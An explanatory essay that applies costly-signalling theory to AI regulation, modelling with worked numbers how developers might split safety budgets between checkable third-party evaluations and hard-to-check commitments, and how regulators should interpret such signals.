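# Costly signalling and AI safety: dividing a fixed budget between checkable evaluations and hard-to-check commitments

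## What is a costly signal, and which signals do AI developers send to regulators?

A costly signal is an action that makes a private fact about one party believable to another party that cannot observe it directly. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers judge job applicants, and political scientists later used it to explain how one state convinces another that a threat or promise is serious. The idea also applies to AI regulation, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems know more than any regulator about how seriously they take safety. Each company has a limited safety budget of money, staff time and computing power. It can spend part of that budget on checkable signals, which are actions or results that an outsider can confirm, such as an evaluation run by a third party. The rest goes to hard-to-check commitments, which are promises and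 internal efforts that outsiders mostly have to take on trust. Whether a regulator can learn anything from how a developer splits its budget depends on what makes a signal believable.

### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

In game theory, a player's *type* is what it knows about itself that others do not. Here a developer is either safe, meaning it would keep up its safety work when nobody is watching, or unsafe, meaning it would cut that work. Two fixed types are enough to show the difficulty, although real companies don't divide so neatly and can change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which applies signalling theory to promises between states about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the standard models hold type fixed while real decision-makers leave office or change their minds.

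Both types want the regulator to believe that they are safe, because they would then face less scrutiny. Asking them is no use, since both will give the same answer. That answer is cheap talk, a message that is free to send and carries no penalty if it proves false. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that corporate ethics statements cannot signal ethical intent on their own, and would do so only if the companies that issue them reliably behaved better than the companies that do not.

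The information gap is wide in practice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and urged governments to "trust but verify". Governments still rely on developers to report their own failures. In October 2026, a new White House task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants the government to see more of companies' internal deployments, where a developer runs a model for its own purposes and may never release it to the public.

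### Why education can inform an employer

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, started from an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be and so, in hiring, buys something like a lottery ticket. The employer does see other things about the applicant. Some of them, such as age, the applicant cannot alter, and Spence called these indices. Spence kept the word *signal* for what the applicant can alter at a cost, and education is the main example. (A developer's record of past accidents is an index in this sense. It may inform a regulator a good deal, but the developer can no longer do anything about it.)

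Suppose that school teaches nothing useful for the job. An employer can still learn something about applicants from their degrees if less productive people need more money, time or mental effort to earn one. There may then be an amount of schooling that the higher wage makes worthwhile for productive applicants but not for the others. An employer who pays degree holders more will find that they do produce more, and will keep paying them more.

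A signal separates two groups by costing one more than the other, so the size of the cost doesn't matter by itself. If both groups found studying equally hard, they would make the same choice, however expensive the degree. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, shows that a signal can separate people even when it costs the better type nothing, or when the better type enjoys sending it, as long as it costs the worse type something. "Unequally costly signal" would be a better name. A regulator should therefore learn little from the fact that a rich AI company paid a million dollars for an evaluation. The evaluation is informative to the extent that a safe developer can pass using work it has already done, while an unsafe one would have to do that work first or find a way to fake it.

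Such a difference in cost can vanish. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, starts from the observation that applications and pitches used to be informative because they took knowledge and effort to produce, and that generative AI now makes them easy to produce. Much of what developers send to regulators is also prose. Writing a detailed, technically fluent safety policy once required people who understood the problem, but a language model can now draft one for either type of developer.

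The regulator's *belief* is the probability it puts on each type of developer after seeing what the developer did. Spence described a loop in which employers set wages according to their beliefs, people decide how much schooling to get based on those wages, and employers then correct their beliefs after seeing how new hires perform. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this loop leaves unchanged, because the behaviour they produce confirms them. The regulator can tell safe developers from unsafe ones in a separating equilibrium, where the two types act differently, but learns nothing in a pooling equilibrium, where they act alike.

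Spence found pooling equilibria in which both groups get the same positive amount of education, because employers treat anyone without it as unproductive. Education then becomes a stable entry requirement that carries no information about productivity. Publishing a safety policy could easily become the same kind of requirement, with every developer having one because lacking one would look terrible, so that having one distinguishes nobody. Which equilibrium arises depends on the costs and rewards, and a numerical model of safety spending makes that dependence exact.

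Spence's job market differs from AI regulation in two ways. First, Spence assumed for simplicity that education adds nothing to productivity, but warned that if it is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. A lot of AI safety work is also productive. A company that stops its chatbot from leaking customers' data protects its sales, so an unsafe developer will do it too. Second, Spence's applicants each enter the market rarely, so they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. The leading AI developers are a handful of firms that bring one model after another to the same few governments, and a reputation for keeping their word could be worth a lot of money to them.

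### What a regulator can give or withhold

The regulator's reward, which is what a developer gains when the regulator believes it is safe, differs by jurisdiction. In the United States it is mainly the freedom to release a model on time. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for the government to have up to 30 days with a powerful new model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a preview at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's critical account,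 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of June, a reversal that Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats as part of a volatile pattern. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't comply. In the EU and California, a developer that the authorities trust can mostly hope for less probing and milder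 enforcement.

Spence's applicants knew the wage schedule before deciding how long to stay in school. American AI developers know less about how regulators will respond to their signals, which makes it hard to choose signals well. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order has three agencies set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified benchmarking process. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework itself, a gap that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examines.

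### Developers' signals, sorted by what an outsider can confirm

Rosenstock suggests asking how "fakeable" any signal is, meaning how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for. The table lists the signals that AI developers commonly send, roughly from hardest to easiest to fake.

| Signal | What an outsider can confirm | What stays out of sight | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
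| Third-party evaluation | The result, for the model version and the access that the evaluator had | Whether customers get the same version; which tests the developer turned down | Checkable |
| Published test results | The figures, and whether some of them repeat once the model is public | Tests that the developer ran and did not report | Partly checkable |
| Compute disclosure | Total computing capacity, roughly, from chip purchases and data centres | The share that goes to safety, and what the developer counts as safety | Total partly checkable, share hard to check |
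| Safety framework (a policy on which dangers call for which safeguards) | The text, and any later change to it | Whether staff follow it when it gets in the way | Text checkable, conduct hard to check |
| Internal safety staffing | Some names and job titles | What these people work on, and whether they can stop a launch | Hard to check |
| Pledge to pause | The wording | Whether the condition for pausing has arrived | Hard to check |

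The top row needs a qualification. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release if developers volunteer them. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, and many of the other leading companies have since joined. That is probably good for safety, but once nearly everyone volunteers, volunteering no longer sets a developer apart, and the regulator learns something new only from the test results.

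Published test results can be long and still give outsiders little they can check. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company did not intend to release the model to the public and gave access only to selected technology partners. Most readers of the card therefore could not repeat the tests. They could confirm that Anthropic was forgoing general sales of its most capable system, but it was harder to confirm its stated reason, that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible.

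For the signals in the lower rows, the company holds the evidence. A pledge to pause typically depends on a finding about what a model can do, and the developer is usually the first, and sometimes the only one, to make that finding. Unless an outside assessor has close to an employee's access, the developer's own staff are best placed to contradict it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore list both whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation among the key instruments of transparency.

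### Four kinds of cost

Signals also differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses these differences to sort signals about AI into four kinds. The scheme goes back to Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which starts from two kinds that scholars of international relations already knew, sunk costs and tied hands. The sender bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, and a tied-hands cost later, only if it breaks its word. Quek named the two remaining combinations installment costs and reducible costs.

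CSET's examples of tied hands include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. Making such a commitment publicly hurts a developer only if it breaks the commitment, which would damage its reputation and perhaps expose it to legal action. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice suggests that breaking a pledge has consequences, but they may not be severe enough to prevent it. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state could feign restraint, wait until AI gave it overwhelming power, and then renege, since it would gain far more than it lost in reputation. A company that expects enormous profits from its next model has a similar but weaker incentive to break its commitments.

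CSET's examples of sunk costs are large investments in testing facilities and requirements for licensing and registration. A developer that builds a costly test site has spent the money whatever it does afterwards. Licensing and registration requirements fit a government better, since a developer does not choose to have a licensing regime. CSET also acknowledges that transparency can conflict with security. A safe developer might refuse outsiders deep access for fear of leaks, so a regulator that treated every refusal as a sign of guilt would sometimes be wrong.

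Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will bear in the future. CSET's examples are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. Good chip accounting would also move compute disclosures up the table. In its study of language models, CSET also counts Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. Quek separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it could stop paying, and argues that the second sort may need tied hands to back them up. A safety team is an installment of the second sort, because management can announce a hundred posts one year and cut them the next.

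A reducible cost is one that the sender pays up front and can earn back later by acting as promised. CSET cites investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. Such a model may cost more to build but is cheaper to monitor, so the developer recovers some of the expense only if it goes on to monitor the model closely.

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, with the cost of the threat set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The result is weak evidence about regulators, because the participants were members of the public judging a story with few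 details about two unnamed countries. It is still a reason to study reducible costs more closely, as they get little attention in debates about AI pledges.

The four kinds of signal differ widely in how much they depend on later checking. For a sunk cost, the regulator needs only proof of payment. A reducible cost requires little more if the developer recovers the money through its own savings, but if someone else returns it, as with a deposit, that party must first verify the developer's conduct. Installments need a check each time one falls due, unless the developer has no way to stop paying. Tied hands depend entirely on checking, because an undetected breach carries no penalty and a promise that the developer can break unseen is therefore cheap talk.

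CSET's scheme leaves open whether a signal costs one type of developer more than the other, which was the question that mattered most to Spence. With tied hands, the cost does differ, because a developer expects to bear it only if it intends to break its pledge. Reducible costs work in a similar way. Sunk and installment costs are the same for both types unless something else makes them differ, such as safety work that only the safe developer has already done. As a tied-hands signal, a pledge to pause therefore creates the right incentive, but only if someone outside the company can tell when the pause is due.

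## When does spending on safety separate a safe developer from an unsafe one?

Testing by an outsider is the easiest signal to put into numbers because, unlike a pledge to pause, it produces a result that the regulator can confirm. The model below has one signal, two types of developer and one regulator. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, so the model is an illustration, and it uses round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

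### One signal, worked through in numbers

Suppose the regulator's reward is worth 12 times the regulator's belief that the developer is safe. A developer gets 12 if the regulator is certain that it is safe, nothing if the regulator is certain that it is unsafe, and 6 if the regulator thinks the two equally likely. The signal is the number of weeks of outside testing that the developer's model gets through without a serious fault left unrepaired. Each week costs a safe developer 1 and an unsafe developer 3, because the unsafe one has more to repair before it can pass. So:

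payoff = 12 × belief − cost per week × weeks of testing

The regulator can treat some number of weeks as proof of safety only if unsafe developers won't copy it and safe developers will still do it. An unsafe developer that copied would collect 12 and pay 3 a week, so copying stops being profitable at 12/3 = 4 weeks. A safe developer pays 1 a week for the same 12 and would put up with as many as 12/1 = 12 weeks. Any length from 4 to 12 weeks can therefore support a separating equilibrium, in which safe developers complete that much testing, unsafe ones do none, and the regulator is right about both. (At exactly 4 weeks an unsafe developer gains nothing either way, and the convention is that it then doesn't bother.)

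Four weeks is the least-cost separation. The safe developer spends 4 and keeps 8. If the regulator expected 10 weeks, the safe developer would keep only 2, and the regulator would learn no more. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) constructs the same outcome for any number of types. The lowest type does what it would do if its type were known, and each higher type then picks the best signal for itself that the type just below would not copy. No other separating equilibrium is better for any sender.

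The safe developer still gets 4 less than the 12 it would have if the regulator could see its type. The unsafe developer gets nothing in either case. The safe developer therefore bears the whole loss caused by the unsafe developer's incentive to lie, and that loss is 4 whether half of all developers are unsafe or one in a thousand.

Separation is only one possible outcome. If half of developers are safe, both types could skip testing and get 6 each. Both could also do the same amount of testing, up to 2 weeks, if the regulator took anything less as a sign of danger. Rasmusen also finds several possible outcomes in a job-market example. The separating amount of education can lie anywhere between about 0.9 and 2.4 units, and pooling, where both types choose the same amount, is possible at zero and at some positive amounts. Which outcome to expect depends on how the regulator would interpret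 an unexpected amount of testing.

Safe developers may not want separation. With no testing, every developer's payoff is 12 times the share of developers that are safe. When that share is above two thirds, the payoff is higher than the 8 a safe developer gets under separation, so in an industry that the regulator already mostly trusts, safe developers would be better off if nobody had started testing.

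### The single-crossing condition

The two types are kept apart by the single-crossing condition, which says that each further unit of the signal costs the unsafe type more than the safe type. An unsafe developer will do one more week of testing only if it raises the regulator's belief by at least 25 percentage points (3/12), while a safe developer needs a rise of only about 8 points. On a graph with weeks on the horizontal axis and belief on the vertical axis, a line through the combinations an unsafe developer finds equally good is three times as steep as the matching line for a safe developer, so the two lines can cross only once. In Sobel's formal version, if a lower type is indifferent between a small signal with a modest response and a larger signal with a better response, every higher type strictly prefers the larger one.

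Now suppose a week of testing costs both types 3. Deterring the unsafe developer takes at least 4 weeks, and the safe developer will do at most 4. At exactly 4 weeks, both types are indifferent between testing and not testing, so the test doesn't separate them. A harder test that costs both types 30 a week doesn't help, because the two limits still meet, now at 0.4 weeks. The separating range runs from 12 divided by the unsafe type's weekly cost to 12 divided by the safe type's weekly cost, and it shrinks to a single point as the two costs converge.

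### When the testing is too short

Four weeks of testing may not be available, because outside evaluators have limited staff, developers want to release, and the American scheme allows at most 30 days. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models a similar limit for job applicants, who can supply only limited hard evidence because, for example, a supervised work trial has a maximum length.

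Suppose testing is capped at 3 weeks and the regulator's prior (its belief, before it sees any signal, that a developer is safe) is one half. If only safe developers tested, an unsafe one could copy them at a cost of 9, collect a reward of 12 and come out 3 ahead, so full separation is impossible. But if every unsafe developer copied, the regulator would learn nothing from testing, the reward would fall to 6, and each unsafe developer would lose 3. So only some unsafe developers copy, and they neither gain nor lose by it. Since copying costs 9, the reward must also be 9, which requires the regulator to put the chance that a developer that tests is safe at 9/12, or 75%.

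The number of imitators follows from that belief. Suppose there are 60 developers, 30 of each type, and all 30 safe ones test. For three quarters of the tested developers to be safe, 10 of the unsafe ones, or one third, must test too. Separation is then partial, because the regulator knows that the 20 untested developers are unsafe but puts the chance that any tested developer is safe at 75%. Vaccari's general formula, in which the belief equals the imitator's cost divided by the full gain from being believed, gives the same figures.

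The prior changes the number of imitators and, up to a point, nothing else:

| Developers that are safe | Unsafe developers that imitate | Belief after 3 weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | one in nine | 75% |
| 50% | one in three | 75% |
| 60% | one in two | 75% |
| 75% | all | 75% |
| 90% | all | 90% |

A more trusting regulator gets no more reassurance from the test, because more unsafe developers copy it until the regulator's belief is back at 75%. Above a prior of 75%, copying is profitable even when every unsafe developer does it. At 90%, for instance, each of them spends 9 for a reward of 10.8. Every developer then takes the test, so the regulator's belief stays where it started and the test becomes an entry requirement of the kind Spence described.

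The length of the cap matters in a similar way. With a prior of one half, a cap of 2 weeks or less lets every unsafe developer imitate, a cap between 2 and 4 weeks lets some imitate, and a cap of 4 weeks or more stops them all. A regulator that lengthens its tests may therefore end pooling but still have imitators, as Vaccari also finds.

These results assume that when developers of differing safety send the same signal, they send it at the cap. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, prove that this must happen under one standard rule for interpreting unexpected signals. If the shared signal were below the cap, a safer developer could stand out by testing slightly more. With many grades of safety, developers in the lowest grades still choose different amounts of testing, while those in the higher grades all test up to the cap. A short test could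 therefore identify the most careless developers but reveal little about differences among the rest.

A regulator that cannot lengthen the test can shrink the reward instead. If certainty of safety were worth 9 instead of 12, perhaps because a pass brought a shorter period of light scrutiny, a 3-week test would be just long enough to deter imitation. The safe developer would spend 3 to gain 9 and keep 6, the same as it keeps with the larger reward, because imitators had already reduced the value of a pass from 12 to 9. In this example, the regulator learns which developers are safe and no developer is worse off. (With a prior above 75%, the change would leave both types worse off.) Conversely, if the reward doubled to 24, a 37.5% belief that a developer is safe would be enough to repay the cost of copying, and with a prior of one half all unsafe developers would copy. Rasmusen shows the same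 effect by raising the productivity of the better workers from 5.5 to 12 while education stays capped at one unit. The weaker workers would then get the degree too, and the separating equilibrium disappears. Similarly, a test that was long enough when early release was worth millions of dollars may be far too short when it is worth billions.

### What makes evidence cheaper for one developer than for another

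All of this depends on the assumed cost ratio of 3 to 1. The relevant cost is what the developer spends beyond what it would spend if nobody were watching. For a safe developer, which has already done the safety work, that is mainly staff time spent helping the testers and explaining what they see.

A careful developer should also have fewer failures to repair. Each failure requires engineering time and a retest, and causes some delay. This advantage is limited by the share of failures that care prevents. Some faults appear in everyone's models because nobody yet knows how to train them out. If a test mostly checked for those faults, both types of developer would spend the same to pass it, so passing would be poor evidence of commitment even if the test were excellent at finding danger.

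Safeguards can also cost a developer sales. Anthropic's policy of retaining data on the use of its Mythos and Fable models to help detect misuse is a recent example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for a weaker third quarter. It also lists unpopular models and a strong competitor, so it is unclear how much the safeguard contributed. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a redesign, worked out with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. By late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

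A developer that would monitor for misuse anyway has already accepted the lost sales, so showing its monitoring to a regulator costs it little more. For a developer that would drop the monitoring if it could, the lost sales are part of the cost of signalling. Spending on safety can separate the two only if there is such a difference in cost. Redesigning the safeguard so that customers no longer mind it probably narrows the difference, because a competitor that cares nothing for safety can then adopt it too. Cheaper safeguards are good for safety, but a developer's choice to use them reveals less about whether it cares about safety.

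Wealth can make it harder for a regulator to separate safe developers from unsafe ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had 131 billion dollars on hand in October 2026, and a company with such reserves will feel the cost of an evaluation much less than a start-up that has to take engineers off its only product. Suppose that wealth halves the weekly cost of testing, to 0.5 for a safe developer and 1.5 for an unsafe one. Four weeks would then cost a rich unsafe developer 6, which it would pay for a reward of 12. Deterring it takes 8 weeks, which would cost it the full 12. Those 8 weeks would cost a rich safe developer 4, the same as 4 weeks cost a poorer one. A regulator that can see how rich a developer is should therefore ask for more testing from the rich. Asking everyone for 4 weeks would let rich unsafe developers through, while asking everyone for 8 would cost a small safe developer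 8 and leave it only 4 of the reward.

One company may have engineers who are unusually good at getting models through tests, and the regulator can't correct for that advantage if it can't see it. The skill may have little to do with whether the company would keep its safeguards in private. If the skill lowers an unsafe developer's cost to 1 a week, the same as the safe developer's, separation fails. If it lowers the cost to 0.5, deterring the unsafe developer takes 24 weeks, twice as long as the safe developer is willing to go.

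AI tools can have this effect on written evidence. Vaccari assumes that AI assistance saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, which narrows the gap between them. In the safety model, if better tools cut the unsafe type's cost from 3 to 2, separation would take 6 weeks. The safe developer would keep 6 instead of 8, and the regulator would learn no more than before.

Vaccari also describes a case in which the single-crossing condition fails over part of the range. AI assistance carries a subscription fee, and the weaker applicant, who gains more from it, subscribes at a lower standard of work. Just above that standard, the weaker applicant has AI help while the stronger one still writes without it, so further improvement takes the weaker applicant less effort. A slightly better document is then no evidence of a stronger applicant. To stand out, the stronger applicant would have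 to produce a far better one, and if that takes more effort than recognition is worth, both submit work of the same quality. Safety policies and risk reports are open to this problem. Supervised testing should be less so, as long as the testers themselves choose what to test.

### How much of the gain signalling wastes

In the least-cost separation, the safe developer spends 4 to secure a reward of 12, so signalling uses up a third of the gain. This share equals the ratio of the safe developer's weekly cost to the unsafe developer's, 1 to 3. If both weekly costs double, separation takes 2 weeks and the safe developer still spends 4. If the reward doubles to 24 instead, separation takes 8 weeks and still uses up a third. But if the reward stays at 12 and only the unsafe developer's weekly cost doubles, to 6, separation takes 2 weeks and costs the safe developer 2, a sixth of the reward.

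Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a similar result for a continuous range of types. They define waste as the share of a sender's gain from being correctly recognised that it burns up in signalling. This share does not depend on how much is at stake or on how difficult the signal is, provided that a harder signal raises every type's cost in the same proportion. In their central case it has a simple formula:

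waste = β / (β + σ)

Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when the sender seems 1 per cent better, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the sender is 1 per cent better. In the standard textbook example both equal 1, and signalling uses up half of the gain. With a σ of 3 it would use up a quarter. Frankel and Kartik apply this to university entrance exams. Making the test easier or harder for everyone may not change the waste, but a test that widened the advantage of able students would reduce it. A regulator that wants to spare safe developers expense should likewise look for tests that are cheap for safe developers and expensive for unsafe ones, rather than tests that are merely short.

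More is wasted when several candidates compete for one prize, because a small lead in reputation is then worth more. In the simplest version of Frankel and Kartik's tournament, the wasted share with N candidates is (N − 1)/N, which is half with two candidates and 80 per cent with five. A regulator that clears every developer that meets its standard does not create such a contest, but a government that awards a single contract to the most trusted developer comes much closer to doing so.

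A cap on testing can also increase total spending. Among the 60 developers in the earlier example, full separation costs 120, or 4 for each of the 30 safe ones. With testing capped at 3 weeks, the safe developers spend 90 and the 10 imitators spend another 90, so the industry spends 180 and the regulator learns less. Some of that money pays for real repairs, even at an unsafe company, and Frankel and Kartik accept that a full account would weigh such benefits against the waste.

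Whether separation is worth the expense depends on the value of the information it reveals. Frankel and Kartik compare separation with pooling in a labour market and find that separation is better when workers differ enough from one another, or when the better ones have a large enough cost advantage. In that market, competition between employers passes the whole value of the information on to the workers. Catching an unsafe AI developer would mainly benefit the public, who are not part of the signalling game, so the cost per detection is a better measure. If half of developers are safe, one safe developer spends 4 for each unsafe one that the regulator identifies. If nine in ten are safe, nine safe developers spend a total of 36 for each unsafe one identified. The cost per detection rises with the share of safe developers, but 36 could still be very little compared with the harm from one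 serious accident.

A fee could replace part of the waste. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models profit-seeking schools that choose both what they charge and how closely they monitor students' effort. If all students are worth hiring, a school with no competitors charges a high fee and issues certificates that carry no information. AI regulation is closer to the paper's other case, in which hiring a weak student does harm. The monopolist then enrols only the strong students and demands almost no effort from them, because the fee provides nearly all of the deterrent to weak students. Competition between schools drives fees down to zero and brings back the costly effort of least-cost separation. In the safety model, a fee of 9 plus 1 week of testing would cost an unsafe developer 12 and so deter it. A safe developer would pay 10 and keep only 2, but 9 of the 10 would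 go to a recipient who could spend it on more evaluators. However, the calculation assumes that a fee of 9 burdens every developer equally, and a sum that would deter a careful start-up from seeking evaluation would matter very little to a company with 131 billion dollars.

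## What should a regulator conclude from a signal it did not expect?

Suppose no AI developer volunteers for outside testing, and then one gives the regulator the results of three weeks of it. The regulator could conclude that this developer is unusually safe. It could also suspect that the developer knows of a fault and wants some good results on file before the fault comes out. The regulator's interpretation matters even if no developer ever does this, because each developer chooses its signal by working out how the regulator would interpret the alternatives. The testing example allows several outcomes for the same costs and rewards, and each depends on how the regulator would interpret signals that nobody sends.

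### Why the same costs and rewards allow many outcomes

A regulator that knows how each type behaves can work out its belief from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a given number of weeks of testing, the rule comes down to:

belief = safe developers that test for this long / all developers that test for this long

If no developer chooses three weeks of testing, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The regulator's conclusion about a developer that does test for three weeks is then an off-path belief, and the basic definition of equilibrium does not restrict it.

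In the running example, the regulator's full trust is worth 12, a week of testing costs a safe developer 1 and an unsafe one 3, and half of developers are safe. If the regulator would treat any testing as a sign that a developer is unsafe, nobody tests and every developer gets 6. If it would treat anything short of 10 weeks as that sign, safe developers test for 10 weeks and are left with 2. Nobody tests for 5 weeks in either case, so the regulator never finds out whether it would have misjudged a developer that did.

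Kreps and Sobel (1994), in the handbook chapter *Signalling*, say that a receiver facing an unexpected signal "threatens with beliefs". In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's plan is a best reply to the other's, the receiver can also make a cruder threat to "blow up the world" if it sees some signal, because it will never have to do so. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring every response to make sense under some belief. But withholding trust does make sense for a regulator that really thinks a developer is dangerous. The regulator isn't bluffing either, since, as Rasmusen points out, players can't choose what they believe.

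Economists therefore look for rules, called refinements, for deciding which off-path beliefs are reasonable. They discard any equilibrium that depends on beliefs the refinement forbids.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, set out the best-known refinement, the intuitive criterion. It takes the payoffs in a proposed equilibrium as given and examines an unexpected signal in two steps:

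1. Find the types that could gain from the signal if the regulator drew the most favourable conclusion possible. Rule out all the others as senders.
2. See whether some type would gain even if the regulator drew the least favourable conclusion that is still open to it. If so, that type will send the signal, and the equilibrium fails.

In the pooling outcome, nobody tests and each developer gets 6. An unsafe developer that tested could get at most 12 minus 3 for each week of testing, which beats 6 only if it tests for less than 2 weeks. A safe developer could get at most 12 minus 1 a week, which beats 6 if it tests for less than 6 weeks. Only a safe developer could gain from testing for between 2 and 6 weeks, so a regulator that sees 3 weeks of testing has to conclude that the developer is safe. The pooling outcome fails because a safe developer can then get 9 instead of 6 by testing for 3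 weeks.

Excessive testing fails too. Suppose safe developers test for 10 weeks and keep 2, but one developer stops at 5 weeks. An unsafe developer could not gain by doing this, because even with full trust it would end up at minus 3. The regulator must therefore conclude that the developer is safe, and a safe developer that stops at 5 weeks keeps 7 instead of 2. The same argument rules out every separating length above 4 weeks, which leaves only the least-cost separation when there are two types.

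The criterion does not help, however, when a signal is smaller than expected. Suppose the regulator expects 4 weeks from safe developers and receives 3. If the regulator fully trusted the developer anyway, an unsafe developer would get a payoff of 3 instead of 0, and a safe one would get 9 instead of 8. Both types could gain, so the regulator may still hold any belief about which type it faces.

### D1 and the type with most to gain

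Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, proposed a family of stricter rules that compare how easily each type could be tempted. The version that later work uses most is D1. For a type t and an unexpected signal m, let D(t, m) be the set of responses by the regulator that would make t better off than in equilibrium, and let D⁰(t, m) be the responses that would leave it exactly as well off. Then:

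if D(t, m) ∪ D⁰(t, m) ⊂ D(t′, m) for some other type t′, the regulator gives t probability zero after seeing m

In words, the regulator rules out a type if any response that would make it even willing to send the signal would make some other type eager to. (When no type could gain from the signal, D1 puts no limit on beliefs.)

The calculation is short in the running example, because responses differ only in how much trust they show. Each type has a minimum reward that would make the unexpected signal worth sending:

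minimum reward = equilibrium payoff + cost per week × weeks of testing

Under D1, the regulator attributes an unexpected signal to whichever type would need the smaller reward to send it, so its conclusion depends on what it expected instead. If it expects 4 weeks of testing and sees 3, an unsafe developer would have needed a reward of 9 (0 plus 9) and a safe one 11 (8 plus 3), so the regulator should conclude that the developer is unsafe. If it had expected no testing, both types would have started from 6. A safe developer would then have needed 9 (6 plus 3) and an unsafe one 15 (6 plus 9). The regulator can't give 15, so the same three weeks would prove that the developer is safe.

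Banks and Sobel's original rule, divinity, is milder than D1. It requires only that the regulator not lower the relative probability of the type that would send the signal for a smaller reward. If nobody normally tests and one developer tests for a week, a safe developer would have needed a reward of 7 to do so, and an unsafe one 9. Divinity then requires the regulator to believe the developer is safe with a probability of at least 50%, the prior, whereas D1 requires 100%.

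D1 looks at one unexpected signal at a time, which can give odd results. In an industry without testing, a safe developer could have stood out with slightly more than 2 weeks of testing. If it does 5½ weeks, the regulator might well wonder why it tested for so long. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) develops a weaker rule, related to Banks and Sobel's, that allows for the possibility that some types might have preferred a different deviation.

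### A third type of developer

The difference between the two refinements matters when there are more than two types. Add a middling developer, which pays 2 for a week of testing and gets a reward of 6 if the regulator recognises it as middling. Let the three types be equally common. Suppose unsafe and middling developers both skip testing. Each gets 3, the average of 0 and 6. Safe developers test for 4½ weeks, just enough to stop middling developers from copying them, and are left with 7.5.

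A middling developer would like to distinguish itself from unsafe ones by doing a little testing, but the intuitive criterion doesn't make this possible. With less than 3 weeks of testing, an unsafe developer could also gain if the regulator mistook it for a safe one and gave it 12, so the regulator may still suspect that a developer testing this little is unsafe. Above 3 weeks, an unsafe developer wouldn't gain even with that reward, but a middling developer can count on only 6, which is too little to justify that much testing. Wolitzky (2024) explains in the MIT lecture *Signaling Games* that the criterion excludes the lowest type only if the signal would be unattractive to that type even with the highest reward, while the middle type can be sure only of the middle reward.

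D1 removes this partial pooling, as the minimum rewards for a single week of testing show:

| Developer | Payoff when unsafe and middling pool | Minimum reward for one week | Weeks under least-cost separation | Payoff under least-cost separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 7 |

The middling type has the lowest minimum, so the regulator attributes a week of testing to it and gives it 6. After subtracting 2 for the testing, the developer is left with 4, which is more than the 3 it gets by pooling, so the pooling equilibrium fails. Only the least-cost separation survives D1. The regulator can now tell all three types apart, but every type of developer is worse off than before.

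### When D1 leaves a single outcome

Cho and Sobel give general conditions under which exactly one outcome survives D1. There must be a finite number of types, and every type must want more trust. The regulator must have one best response to any belief and must trust safer types more. The single-crossing condition must hold, signals and responses must vary continuously, and for each type the payoff from being recognised must have a single peak as testing increases. If long enough tests exist to deter every imitator, the surviving outcome is the least-cost separation. (With more than one kind of signal, D1 still determines what each type earns, but not always which mix of signals it sends.)

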